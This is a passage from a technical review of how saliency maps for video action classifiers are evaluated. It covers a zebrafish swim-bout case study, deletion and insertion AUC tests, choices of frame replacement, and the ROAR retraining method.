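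The spatial stream's map casts doubt on the claim about steadiness. It was also brightest on the upper half of the tail, and Breier and Onken suggest that the two streams respond to very similar features. But the spatial stream has no access to movement over time, so its bright trunk can't reflect steadiness, and a bright trunk in the temporal stream's map isn't much evidence of steadiness either. The temporal stream might respond to how far the trunk moves between two frames, without tracking it through the bout. Its higher accuracy shows that flow contains useful information that a single frame lacks, but not that the network uses the pattern of the whole bout.

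### Frame scores and the amount of motion

Thinning 150 frames to 86 makes each flow frame span about 1.75 camera frames. Flow frames 7 to 46 therefore run from roughly 40 to 270 milliseconds into the clip, and the tail starts moving at about 50 milliseconds. According to *Whole-brain imaging of freely-moving zebrafish*, larval bouts last 100 to 200 milliseconds, so a typical bout would end by 250 milliseconds, though J-turns can last longer. The relevance is high for about as long as the fish is moving.

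One hypothesis is that the frame scores partly follow the amount of motion, because of how the first layer works. Each filter in that layer spans all 85 flow frames at once. If $z_{k,t}$ is what flow frame $t$ contributes to filter $k$ at some position, meaning its flow multiplied by the filter's weights for that frame, the filter's output is

$$h_k = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{t=1}^{85} z_{k,t}\Big),$$

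where $b_k$ is a constant. After this sum the network has no time axis. When relevance propagation returns to the input, the proportional rule gives frame $t$ a share of $z_{k,t} / \sum_s z_{k,s}$. A frame without movement gets nothing. If a filter has equal weights for three frames in which the tail moves by 6, 3 and 0 pixels, they receive two thirds, one third and none of its relevance, whatever the later layers do with the sum.

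The weights probably did start out similar. Breier and Onken took filters from a network trained on photographs, repeated the filters' three colour channels 56⅔ times to fill the 170 flow channels, and added random noise. They then trained for only five passes through the data. The hypothesis could still well be wrong, because training may have made the weights less similar, and some versions of Deep Taylor Decomposition use a rule at the input that ignores how large the flow is.

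If this is right, the frame scores are accurate in a sense, because frames with more movement do contribute more in a network that adds up movement. But the scores would follow the same curve whether the network was adding up movement of the trunk, the tail tip or the gel, so they can't support the claim that it recognises characteristic tail movements.

A first test of this hypothesis would correlate the average size of the flow in each frame with the frame's score. A high correlation would fit the hypothesis but not settle it, because the frames with the most movement might also be the most useful for classification, and the network might rely on them for that reason. A better test would take two flow frames from the same clip with equal movement but different scores, set each to zero in turn, and compare how far the network's confidence falls. If the scores contain information beyond the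 amount of motion, removing the higher-scored frame should usually reduce confidence more. A synthetic version of the fish task, with the informative movement placed at a known time, could test the same thing under tighter control.

### Agreement between methods

As a validation, Breier and Onken also made maps with the plain gradient and with Guided Backprop, which sends a signal back through the network much as the gradient does but sets negative values to zero. They report that these maps were slightly fuzzier but led to similar insights, and that both methods also revealed the corner. They judged the similarity from the averaged pictures and give no measure of it.

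The bright corner also appears in the gradient map, so it probably didn't come from a quirk in the Deep Taylor rules. The gradient map is also some evidence that the original network was sensitive to slight changes in the corner. It doesn't show that the movement of the gel, a larger change, decided the network's answer for any clip.

Three matching maps are stronger evidence than one only to the extent that the methods make their mistakes independently. Suppose each method marks the corner with probability 0.9 if the network uses it and 0.3 if it doesn't. If the methods' errors were independent, three maps that mark the corner would multiply the odds that the network uses it by $(0.9/0.3)^3 = 27$. If the methods always made the same mistakes, the factor would be 3, the same as for a single map. All three methods passed signals backwards through the same weights for the same kind of input,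 so the true factor is probably closer to 3. Two of them also discard negative signals, and critics have argued that both Guided Backprop and Deep Taylor Decomposition respond too little to a network's later layers. Covering the corner and running the network forwards would be a more independent check than adding another backward method.

Agreement among the three methods also doesn't establish what a bright region means. All three can mark the trunk without showing whether the classifier relies on steadiness or width of swing.

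### The corner that nobody could see

The best argument for these maps is that they led Breier and Onken to something they weren't looking for. A sceptic can discount a map that marks the tail, because the viewer already expected the tail to matter. But nobody expected the corner to matter, and nobody could have found the gel's movement by watching the videos. Researchers have made similar discoveries with still images. For example, heise's *Smart Hans effect* reports that an explanation method exposed a model that classified Covid images partly by notes at the edge of the picture.

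This is good evidence that the maps can expose a flaw in the data, which is useful, but weaker evidence that they show what the network relies on. The gel seems to have moved only in spontaneous bouts, so averaging the optical flow for each class, without any network, might also have shown a bright corner for spontaneous bouts and a dark one for prey bouts.

One detail in the maps counts against this sceptical explanation. Breier and Onken included every clip both the right way up and flipped top to bottom, so across the full set of inputs the gel must move as much in the bottom left corner as in the top left. A map that merely followed movement would be symmetrical on average. The relevance on the tail was symmetrical, as they expected, but the corner was bright only at the top. The imbalance can't come from the full set of clips, so it probably comes from the network, which may have learned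 to use the gel in one corner and not the other. (The missing 1,578 maps could also explain it, but only if the software had failed unevenly on flipped and unflipped clips.)

Painting the corners white was a sensible precaution in any case, since it barely reduced accuracy. Some later software for classifying larval swims keeps the gel out of the input by using tracked body positions. Because the corner highlighting is lopsided, the original network could also be tested without covering anything, by comparing the original and flipped versions of each clip, which Breier and Onken already had. If the gel moves more on one side of the fish, flipping a spontaneous clip should change the network's confidence, and the change should be largest for the clips whose maps are brightest in the corner.

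## Deletion and insertion tests

Deletion and insertion tests check a whole saliency map, whereas painting over the corners of a zebrafish clip would check only one region that somebody already suspected. The tests remove parts of the clip, or put them back, in the order of the map's scores, and record how the network's confidence changes. The result doesn't depend on human annotations.

### The procedure

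A deletion test has four steps:

1. Run the network on the original clip and record its confidence in the predicted label, $c_0$.
2. Sort the parts of the clip by their scores, highest first.
3. Replace the highest-scored parts with something uninformative, such as a blur, run the network again, and record its confidence in the same label, $c_1$.
4. Carry on down the list until nothing of the original clip remains, after $K$ steps.

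An insertion test starts from the fully replaced clip and restores the original parts in the same order. Either way, the result is a curve of confidence against the fraction of the clip removed or restored, and the score is the area under it:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{c_{k-1}+c_k}{2}.$$

If the map ranks the parts well, confidence falls early in the deletion test, which gives a low AUC, and rises early in the insertion test, which gives a high AUC.

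Details vary between papers. *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) takes the plain average of $c_1$ to $c_K$, which leaves out the starting clip. The omission matters when there are only eight steps, but hardly at all when there are a hundred.

An older version of the test did not use AUC. Gaya-Morey and colleagues report that researchers working on still images looked for the smallest set of pixels whose removal took confidence below a chosen level, or whose preservation kept it above one. This is close to looking for a small necessary or sufficient set, but the result depends on the level chosen. The area under the whole curve does not require choosing a level, but it is harder to interpret.

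### Frames, regions or both

With video, the "parts" can be whole frames, regions within each frame, or regions anywhere in the clip.

For a TimeSformer clip, a sweep over whole frames removes the eight frames one at a time. It tests whether the map locates the evidence correctly in time, and its result depends on the rule used to convert the map into frame scores. A sweep within frames removes the top-ranked patches from every frame at once, for instance seven per frame in each of 28 steps. Only the ranking inside each frame affects the result, so this sweep tests whether the map locates the evidence correctly within each frame. A joint sweep ranks all 1,568 patches together and removes 56 per step, regardless of frame.

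The joint sweep needs scores that are comparable across frames. Suppose a map marks the right place in every frame, but its scores in frame 5 are ten times too high. A joint sweep deletes all of frame 5 before it deletes anything from the other frames, while a sweep within frames gives the same result as it would for a correct map.

Most published scores come from joint sweeps, which can be weak evidence about timing. Li and colleagues tested ten methods on 25 labels from Something-Something V2, a dataset built around movement. On their 3D convolutional network, Grad-CAM had the highest insertion score, 0.54, against 0.39 for STEP, their own learned-mask method. Grad-CAM's maps on that network have only two time steps for 16 frames, so they can barely separate the first half of a clip from the second. Li and colleagues suggest that the network depends on continuous regions rather than on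 certain frames. Another possible explanation is that a map can score well in a joint sweep if it gets the location right, even when the timing is wrong.

Vasu and colleagues test their two masks in separate sweeps. They blur regions and track confidence in the object label, then freeze frames and track confidence in the action label. A mistake in one mask can still change the other's score, because the region sweep keeps the unimportant frames frozen and the frame sweep starts from a clip whose unimportant regions are already blurred.

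### An example with eight frames

Suppose frames 3 and 4 of an eight-frame clip are nearly identical. The network's confidence is 0.9 if either is present and 0.2 otherwise. Map A ranks frames 3 and 4 first. Map B ranks frame 3 first and frame 4 last.

| Frames restored or removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 to 7 | 8 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, map A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.856 |
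| Insertion, map B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.856 |
| Deletion, map A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | **0.331** |
| Deletion, map B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.856** |

For insertion, the first interval contributes the average of 0.2 and 0.9, and the other seven contribute 0.9 each, so the AUC is $(0.55 + 7 \times 0.9)/8 = 0.856$ for both maps. For deletion, map A gets $(0.9 + 0.55 + 6 \times 0.2)/8 = 0.331$, while map B gets $(7 \times 0.9 + 0.55)/8 = 0.856$ because frame 4 keeps confidence at 0.9 until the last step. (With the plain average of $c_1$ to $c_8$, map A would get 0.288 for deletion.) A random ranking would average 0.681 on both tests, so map B does worse than chance on deletion even though its insertion score is the best possible.

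A map scores well on insertion if it ranks a sufficient frame near the top. Ranking an equally good frame at the bottom, as map B does, doesn't lower the score. A map scores well on deletion only if it ranks highly all the evidence that must be removed before the prediction changes, which here means both copies.

The tests swap roles when the network needs two frames together. Suppose confidence is 0.9 only if frames 2 and 7 are both present, as in a clip of something coming closer. One map ranks 2 and 7 first, and another ranks 2 first and 7 last. The insertion AUC is 0.769 for the first map and 0.244 for the second. Both maps get a deletion AUC of 0.244 because removing frame 2 is enough to ruin the prediction, so deletion can't detect that the second map misses frame 7.

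*Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues, 2022) subtracts the deletion AUC from the insertion AUC and calls the result the overall score. In both examples the better map gets 0.525 and the worse one gets 0, so the overall score identifies the worse map. But it doesn't show whether that map missed a duplicate or a partner, which is more useful to know about a video.

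### Does insertion favour large masks?

Vasu and colleagues argue that deletion should count for more than insertion because insertion favours methods that mark more of the clip. Their argument concerns binary masks, which mark each position as in or out. A sweep handles the positions inside the mask first and the rest in arbitrary order.

They compare a small mask, covering a fraction $a_1$ of the clip, with a larger one that contains it and covers $a_2$. They call a mask faithful if its insertion curve never falls, rises by ever smaller steps inside the mask, and then stays flat until the last position of the clip brings back full confidence in a single jump. The small mask's curve goes flat at $a_1$. If the larger mask's curve keeps climbing to $a_2$ with a slope of at least $\sigma$, the space between the curves contains a triangle, so

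$$\mathrm{AUC}_2 - \mathrm{AUC}_1 \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,(a_2 - a_1)^2.$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and masks of 10% and 30%, the larger mask is ahead by at least 0.02. For deletion, they assume that removing the small mask already lowers confidence to its minimum, the level of a fully blurred clip. The two deletion curves then coincide, so mask size makes no difference.

The assumptions behind the insertion result nearly contradict each other. For the small mask to be faithful, confidence must stay flat while the sweep restores everything outside it, including the extra positions in the larger mask. Yet restoring those same positions must raise confidence in the larger mask's sweep. One step before the end, each sweep has restored every position but one. If both are missing the same position, the two clips are identical and must get the same confidence, but the definition assigns them different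 values. If the missing positions differ, one position out of about 400,000 must account for the whole difference in confidence, which is hard to imagine in an ordinary classifier.

The two results also rest on different assumptions about the small mask. For deletion, it contains all the evidence. If that were also true for insertion, confidence would reach its full value once the sweep had restored the small mask, and the two insertion curves would coincide as well. The larger mask scores better on insertion only where it contains evidence that the small one lacks, and then it seems to deserve the better score.

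Vasu and colleagues accept that their definition is idealised, and they also ran an empirical check. They built artificial masks covering 5% to 60% of the clip, taking a fixed share of the positions from the top of a gradient map and choosing the rest at random. With a share of 0.9, insertion AUC rose from 0.314 to 0.505 as the masks grew, while deletion AUC fell from 0.242 to 0.218. Across all the shares they tried, insertion improved by 16% to 61% and deletion by 9% to 12%, so deletion also depends on mask size, but less than insertion does. The check doesn't isolate size, because larger masks also include more positions from the gradient map. At a share of 0.9, these positions make up 4.5% of the clip in the smallest masks and 54% in the largest, so some of the gain on insertion must come from the added evidence.

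Their comparison of real methods doesn't follow mask size either. These are their region scores on EGTEA, a set of kitchen videos filmed from the cook's point of view, for a convolutional network:

| Method | Share of pixels in the mask | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasu and colleagues' two masks | 12% | 0.75 | **0.27** |
| The same method with a single mask | 20% | **0.81** | 0.43 |
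| Extremal Perturbation | 51% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| STEP | 56% | 0.70 | 0.51 |

The smallest masks beat the last two methods on insertion, although those two would lead if mask size were the main influence on the score. A binary mask leaves most of the sweep in an arbitrary order, which may well lower the scores of small masks. That would be a reason to compare masks of equal size or to require a full ranking from each method, but it isn't much of a reason to set insertion aside, especially when the goal is to find the sufficient evidence.

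### Two comparisons of video methods

Gaya-Morey and colleagues compared ten saliency methods on TimeSformer and two convolutional networks, TANet and TPN. They chose only clips that all three networks classified correctly, 30 from each of three datasets: Kinetics-400, UCF101 (YouTube clips of 101 actions) and ETRI-Activity3D (everyday activities filmed indoors with fixed cameras). They counted 2,700 maps in total, but this includes maps for Grad-CAM and the related saliency tubes on TimeSformer, where neither method could run. The real number is probably 2,520.

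Six of the methods, among them Video LIME and Video RISE, were removal methods that they adapted to video. The sampled occlusion method slides a block through space and time, and the leave-one-out method removes one irregular region at a time. AOSA, which is Uchiyama and colleagues' method, was among the four existing methods in the comparison. The scores for TPN, where every method could run, give a fair picture of the rest:

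| Method, on TPN | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC | Average drop | Pointing game | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video LIME | **0.150** | **0.765** | 31.9% | 33% | **17.7%** |
| Saliency tubes | 0.170 | 0.708 | 19.1% | 27% | 16.8% |
| Video RISE | 0.179 | 0.670 | **6.1%** | 33% | 15.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.197 | 0.689 | 24.1% | 10% | 15.3% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.242 | 0.657 | 76.2% | 37% | 16.2% |
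| Sampled occlusion | 0.258 | 0.571 | 40.2% | **53%** | 12.0% |
| AOSA | 0.350 | 0.576 | 22.1% | 23% | 14.1% |

Video LIME had the best deletion and insertion scores on all three networks, but Video RISE had the smallest average drop on all three, at 3.1% on TANet and 0.8% on TimeSformer. Average drop measures how much confidence falls on only one altered clip, which is blurred more strongly where the map's score is lower. A poor map could do well on this measure, because one that gave every region the highest score would leave the clip unchanged and have a drop of zero. Gaya-Morey and colleagues suspect that Video RISE's lead comes partly from maps that leave more of the clip unblurred.

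The removal scores depend partly on the network as well as the map. All eight methods that could run on TimeSformer had a higher insertion AUC there than on TANet, and seven of the eight also had a higher deletion AUC. Better maps can't explain both results, because they should raise insertion AUC and lower deletion AUC. A simpler explanation is that blurring reduces TimeSformer's confidence less. Gaya-Morey and colleagues recommend measuring how each network responds to random removal and correcting the scores for it. Without that correction, deletion AUCs of 0.17 on one network and 0.19 on another don't show which map is better. The tests also used the same blur that their removal methods had used to make the maps, which may have given those methods an advantage over Grad-CAM and saliency tubes.

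Uchiyama and colleagues, who introduced AOSA, judged it more favourably. Ordinary occlusion covers a fixed place, so a moving object moves out from behind the patch. They place patches on a grid in the first frame, 196 of them on their smaller clips, and move each one with the optical flow. They cover each patch together with the three that move most like it, so that a person's arms and body tend to be hidden together. They also made a faster version that estimates each patch's effect from the gradient.

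They tested the method on all 3,783 test clips of UCF101 and on ten clips for every label of Kinetics-700 and Kinetics-400, with four networks and 28 steps per sweep. On UCF101 with R3D, a 3D convolutional network, the results were:

| Method | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOSA | 0.158 | **0.646** | **0.489** |
| Grad-CAM | 0.206 | 0.632 | 0.426 |
| Ordinary occlusion | 0.160 | 0.585 | 0.424 |
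| STEP | 0.146 | 0.560 | 0.414 |
| SmoothGrad | **0.058** | 0.357 | 0.299 |

Uchiyama and colleagues conclude that AOSA performs best overall. That holds for UCF101 and Kinetics-700, but on Kinetics-400 with TimeSformer the differences were tiny, and SmoothGrad scored slightly higher (0.075) than AOSA (0.069) and its faster version (0.072).

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of a clip, had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score in all six combinations of network and dataset. Its maps tend to mark small, scattered spots. These may be individually important pixels, as Uchiyama and colleagues suggest, or deleting scattered spots may disturb the network wherever they are. A researcher who reported only one test would have called SmoothGrad either the most faithful method by a wide margin or the least faithful, depending on the test.

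AOSA beat Grad-CAM in Uchiyama and colleagues' tests on R3D, but lost to it in Gaya-Morey and colleagues' tests on both networks where Grad-CAM could run. The studies used different networks, clip sizes and samples, so both results could be correct. A finding that one method is more faithful than another therefore applies to a particular setup, and a laboratory with its own network would have to repeat the comparison.

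### When removal and localisation disagree

The methods' rankings by deletion and by the pointing game correlate at about 0.2 on TANet and TPN and about zero on TimeSformer, so how often a method's maps fall on the person is almost no guide to how well they rank the evidence. On TPN, sampled occlusion had by far the best pointing-game score but one of the weaker deletion scores. On TimeSformer, leave-one-out had the best pointing-game score, 43%, but Video LIME, with 23%, did far better on deletion.

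The localisation scores are somewhat noisy because they come from 30 clips per network, so the 53% is 16 hits and Video LIME's 33% is ten. Gaya-Morey and colleagues point out that the overlap scores, all below 20% on average, may also be low partly because the boxes were drawn around the whole body.

The two families of scores may conflict because they measure different things. The boxes in UCF101 surround the person performing the action, but in a clip of cricket bowling, several methods marked the wicket, which lies outside the box. If removing the wicket lowers confidence and removing the bowler doesn't, the maps correctly show what the network relies on, and the localisation score is low because the network learned to use the wicket.

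Gaya-Morey and colleagues go further and argue that localisation depends mainly on the network, and is therefore better for comparing networks than methods. Their results don't really support this. On TPN alone, pointing-game scores ranged from 10% to 53% across the methods, while Video LIME's scores ranged only from 23% to 33% across the networks. A low localisation score can come from the network, the method or both, and finding out which requires a removal test on the same clips.

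Papers define the pointing game differently. Uchiyama and colleagues count a hit in a frame whenever a circle of seven pixels around the brightest point touches the box. They report hit rates of 68% and 75% for AOSA on UCF101 clips, compared with 23% to 30% in the other study.

### Are the scores reliable?

In psychology, a test score is reliable if repeated measurements agree. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) applied this idea to still images. It ranked a set of saliency methods by a removal score, separately for each image, and measured how well the rankings agreed using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The highest alpha for any version of the score was 0.48, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, so a method that ranks first on one image may rank last on another.

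A score isn't necessarily bad because it ranks methods differently on different images, though. If Grad-CAM works well on large objects and plain gradients work well on small ones, a perfect measure of faithfulness would also rank them differently from image to image. Consistent rankings don't prove that a score is good, either. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which uses adapted versions of the same tests, makes the general point that reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it. A score that always favoured smooth maps would rank the methods the same way every time, whatever the network did.

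It also matters what the score is for. If the rankings from two clips correlate at $r$ on average, the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing estimates the reliability of an average over $n$ clips as

$$\frac{n r}{1 + (n-1) r}.$$

With $r = 0.2$ and 30 clips this comes to 0.88, so an average can be reliable even when single clips are not. This helps when comparing methods, but not when a doctor or biologist wants to know whether the map for a particular clip is right.

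For video, Li and colleagues proposed their own reliability measure in 2021. It rests on two assumptions: a map from a sensible method should beat a random map on the same clip, and different clips should rank the methods alike. If $w_p$ is the share of methods that beat a random map on clip $p$, and $\rho_{pq}$ is the rank correlation between the methods' scores on clips $p$ and $q$, then

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{p<q} w_p w_q\, \rho_{pq}}{\sum_{p<q} w_p w_q}.$$

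They applied it to five saliency methods, leaving out their own, and found deletion much less reliable than insertion. They therefore dropped deletion, which Vasu and colleagues later preferred. In their view, removing scattered pixels produces clips that fool the network. In one example, they removed 20% of the pixels, once at random and once by Grad-CAM's ranking. The randomly damaged clip was easier for a person to recognise, yet the network's confidence in it was lower.

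The formula doesn't mark down a test that prefers random maps, which was the purpose of the first assumption. Suppose random maps beat all five methods on 90 clips out of 100, while on the other ten every method beats the random map and the rankings agree perfectly. The 90 failures have a weight of zero, so they drop out of both sums and $\alpha$ is 1. The example of the damaged clips also relies partly on whether a person can recognise them, which is a poor guide to how much of the network's evidence is left. Even so, their explanation is plausible, and SmoothGrad's lopsided scores fit it well.

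More recently, Vasu and colleagues tested repeatability by running the learned-mask methods with three random seeds on Something-Something V2. The standard deviations of the AUCs were mostly below 0.01. In a clip-by-clip comparison on EGTEA, their region masks beat STEP's on deletion by an average of 0.142 (p far below 0.001), while the difference on insertion was 0.006 and not statistically significant. Averages over a few hundred clips therefore seem stable, but they can still reflect the way a test damages the clip.

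The result that casts the most doubt on explanation maps comes from *From Movements to Metrics* (2024), which studied a network that recognises actions from the 3D positions of a person's joints. Blanking out a joint would produce an impossible skeleton, so the researchers shifted the joints that a map scored highest by between 2.5 and 80 centimetres, with the same shift in every frame, and measured how far the prediction changed. A larger change should mean a more faithful map. For the action "writing", a shift of 2.5 centimetres gave 2.08 for Grad-CAM and 2.19 for random scores, with wide margins of error. For "jump up", small shifts changed almost nothing. At 80 centimetres the random scores did clearly better, with 5.47 against 2.28.

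The researchers conclude that faithfulness scores of this kind are unreliable for their network, and recommend measuring how stable a map is under small changes to the input. But they tested only one network and two actions, and their results have at least two explanations. The score may be faulty, perhaps because shifts scattered over the whole body distort a skeleton more than shifts to a few neighbouring joints, or the score may be right and Grad-CAM may be no better than chance at finding the joints this network relies on. Like Li and colleagues in their first assumption, the researchers assume that Grad-CAM must beat random scores, and they have no independent evidence for this in their data. Measuring stability doesn't settle the matter, because a map that marked the right hand in every clip would be perfectly stable even if the network didn't rely on that hand.

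## What to put in place of a removed frame

Deletion and insertion tests need a replacement for each removed frame, because most video networks accept only a fixed number of frames. The choice of replacement affects the scores, and researchers disagree about which one distorts them least.

### The off-distribution objection

Suppose someone replaces frame 5 of a clip with plain grey, and the network's confidence in "putting down" falls from 0.9 to 0.4. It is natural to conclude that the network was using frame 5. The objection to this runs:

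1. No training clip had a grey frame between two ordinary ones, so the altered clip is off-distribution, meaning unlike anything the network learned from.
2. A network's confidence can fall on such a clip just because the clip is strange.
3. The size of the fall doesn't reveal whether strangeness or missing evidence caused it.
4. So the fall doesn't show that the network used frame 5.

Vasu and colleagues came across a clear example of the second premise when they enlarged their clips from 224 by 224 pixels to 512 by 512. Confidence dropped from 0.855 to 0.215, even though they had removed nothing. They attributed the drop to the classifiers having been trained only at the smaller size.

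The effect can be very large on still images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested a network in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that correctly classified 76.68% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on photographs damaged in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original network couldn't use it.

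The objection is right that a single fall proves little, but it doesn't make removal tests worthless. Write the fall for frame $t$ as

$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus t}) = e_t + s_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the effect of the missing evidence and $s_t$ the effect of strangeness. If $s_t$ is about the same for every frame, the frames still come out in the right order, and a control replacement like Han and Kim's cancels it. Unfortunately, $s_t$ probably varies. A grey frame in the middle of a clip interrupts two transitions, while one at the end interrupts only one. On a network that is sensitive to flicker, a map that always ranked the middle frames first could therefore get a good deletion score without locating any evidence.

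A deletion score can also look excellent because the clip was already badly degraded before the test began. In one setting that Vasu and colleagues tried on Something-Something V2, the frame mask shrank to almost nothing, and the deletion AUC for frames was 0.026. The insertion AUC was 0.042, so average confidence was near zero whether frames were being deleted or inserted. They warn that a low deletion AUC alone is not evidence of a good explanation.

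### What each replacement destroys or lets through

Take eight frames of a zebrafish larva sweeping its tail to one side, with the tip 2 pixels further over in each frame, and remove frames 4 and 5. This is how far the tip then moves between one frame and the next:

| Replacement for frames 4 and 5 | 1→2 | 2→3 | 3→4 | 4→5 | 5→6 | 6→7 | 7→8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original clip) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
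| Copy of the last kept frame | 2 | 2 | **0** | **0** | **6** | 2 | 2 |
| Copy of the nearest kept frame | 2 | 2 | **0** | **6** | **0** | 2 | 2 |
| Perfectly generated frames | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Both kinds of copy preserve appearance, since every frame in the altered clip is a real picture of the fish. But the tail stops during each run of identical frames, and where two runs meet, it jumps three times as far as it ever moved between frames in the original. Vasu and colleagues write that copying the nearest kept frame reduces the temporal dynamics to exactly zero, which is true only within a run or if a single frame is left in the whole clip. Wide swings are typical of spontaneous bouts, so copying frames in a prey bout might push a network towards "spontaneous" by adding a large movement, even if the removed frames were unimportant.

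(A network that receives optical flow offers a way round this. Setting a flow frame to zero stops the tail without adding a jump, because the other flow frames stay as they were.)

Replacing a frame with a grey, black or average-coloured one removes both its appearance and its motion. This keeps the least information from the original frame, but it adds two abrupt changes, one before the replacement and one after, in which nearly every pixel changes. Wijayasingha argues that such frames, and blurred ones, can break the continuity that video networks depend on.

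Blur removes fine detail but keeps colours and rough layout. Vasu and colleagues prefer it for regions within a frame because the result stays closer to the training clips. However, the classifier can still use the information that remains. A blurred tennis court is still a large green or blue rectangle, so a network that recognises tennis by the court may hardly respond to the blur, and the test will then understate how much it relies on the court. Blur can also hide small movements, such as those of a larva's tail, while leaving larger ones visible, such as a person walking across the picture.

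Interpolation blends the kept frames on either side, pixel by pixel. It doesn't move the fish's tail to the positions in between. Frame 4 would show the tail from frame 3 at two thirds of its strength and the tail from frame 6 at one third, so the fish would have two faint tails. The background doesn't change because it is the same in both frames.

A generative model could draw the tail where it really was. The clip would look natural, but it would again contain the evidence the tester removed. Wijayasingha avoids generated frames for this reason. Even if a generator can restore a frame from the rest of the clip, that doesn't show that the classifier could do without it, because the generator also uses knowledge from its own training, which the classifier may not have.

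With a transformer, the frame's patches can simply be left out. Attention is a weighted sum over whichever patches are present, so TimeSformer could in principle run on the 1,372 patches of seven frames, and the patches after the gap would keep their original time codes. This adds no false image, but the input is still off-distribution for a network trained only on complete clips. A transformer trained partly on incomplete clips would be a better candidate. In a convolutional network, closing the gap would put frame 4 next to frame 6 and double the apparent speed between them. Wijayasingha describes an earlier method, *Play Fair*, that modifies the network to accept clips of different lengths, and points out that the resulting explanations apply to the modified network.

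### How much the replacements disturb a network

Wijayasingha compared five replacements by two measures. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the network's probabilities for the original and altered clips. It is 0 when they are identical and about 0.69 at most (with natural logarithms). The maximum mean discrepancy compares the clips' embeddings, the vectors that the network computes internally. All the values below are multiplied by 10,000:

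| Replacement | UCF101, predictions | UCF101, embeddings | Something-Something V2, predictions | Something-Something V2, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a past frame | **3.6** | **0.04** | **107.6** | **12.3** |
| Copy of a future frame | 3.7 | **0.04** | 116.3 | 14.2 |
| Interpolation | 4.2 | 0.13 | 143.6 | 20.6 |
| Zeros | 10.6 | 5.09 | 189.7 | 19.9 |
| Mean of the kept frames | 10.9 | 5.59 | 187.4 | 20.5 |

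Copying a past frame is the mildest replacement on both datasets, but it changes the predictions thirty times as much on Something-Something V2 as on UCF101. That is ten times as much as zeros change them on UCF101. Zeros change the predictions 2.9 times as much as copying does on UCF101, but only 1.8 times as much on Something-Something V2. Interpolation is nearly as mild as copying on UCF101, but on Something-Something V2 it disturbs the embeddings as much as a blank frame does. This may be because interpolation can show a moving object as two faint copies, which would confuse a network that relies on movement but not one that relies on scenery.

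The comparison changes the network along with the dataset, though, so motion may not account for the whole factor of thirty. Wijayasingha used MC3-18, a convolutional network, on UCF101, and V-JEPA 2, a transformer, on Something-Something V2. The absolute sizes, such as 107.6 (a divergence of only 0.011), are also hard to judge because the description omits the number of frames replaced per clip.

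A small divergence may also not be desirable. Putting the original frame back would give a divergence of zero but remove nothing. In a clip of someone swimming, a copied frame still shows the pool, so the low divergence on UCF101 could mean that copying disturbs the network little or that it fails to remove the evidence. A better comparison would replace only frames that the network doesn't rely on, because any change in its output would then come from the disturbance, not from lost evidence.

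Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes a Video a Video*, had already faced this difficulty when they measured how much action recognition depends on motion. To remove motion without introducing other artefacts, they built a generator that supplies frames without using the clip's label, and a selector that picks frames without using motion. Simpler baselines had put the effect of motion at 25% on UCF101 and 15% on Kinetics, but with the new tools the estimates fell to 6% and 5%. If the lower estimates are right, about three quarters of the apparent effect on UCF101 came from something other than motion, such as the artificial look of the altered clips or a poor choice of frames. The new estimates may be too low, though, because a generator can put back some of the motion, and a selector that finds unusually informative frames would make motion seem less necessary than it is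 for ordinary frames.

### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues' method, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deals with the strangeness of altered images by training networks on them. They compute a map for every training and test image and replace the highest-scored 10% of pixels with the average colour. They then train a network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. They repeat this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, training five networks each time. If the maps are good, accuracy should fall quickly. On ImageNet and two smaller collections, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than random scores. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of many noisy gradients, did far better.

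ROAR measures a different network from the one the maps explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the original network very probably used the removed pixels. This is mostly right, because if the original network had ignored all those pixels, it would still work on the altered images, and retraining should find a solution at least as good. When accuracy doesn't fall, however, we can infer little about the original network, because the new one may have learned to use a substitute for those pixels.

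An experiment on artificial data by Hooker and colleagues illustrates the problem. Their data had 16 features. All 16 had noise in common, but only 4 carried the signal that decides the label. They tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 features without signal first. Under ordinary deletion, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. Under ROAR, accuracy held until the test reached the 4 with signal. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the ranking was bad and that only ROAR revealed it. But a linear model can have good reason to use a feature without signal, because it can use that feature to cancel the shared noise.

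A version with three features makes this easier to see. Let $z$ be the signal and $n$ the noise, both drawn from a standard normal distribution, and let

$$x_1 = z + n, \qquad x_2 = 2z + n, \qquad x_3 = n.$$

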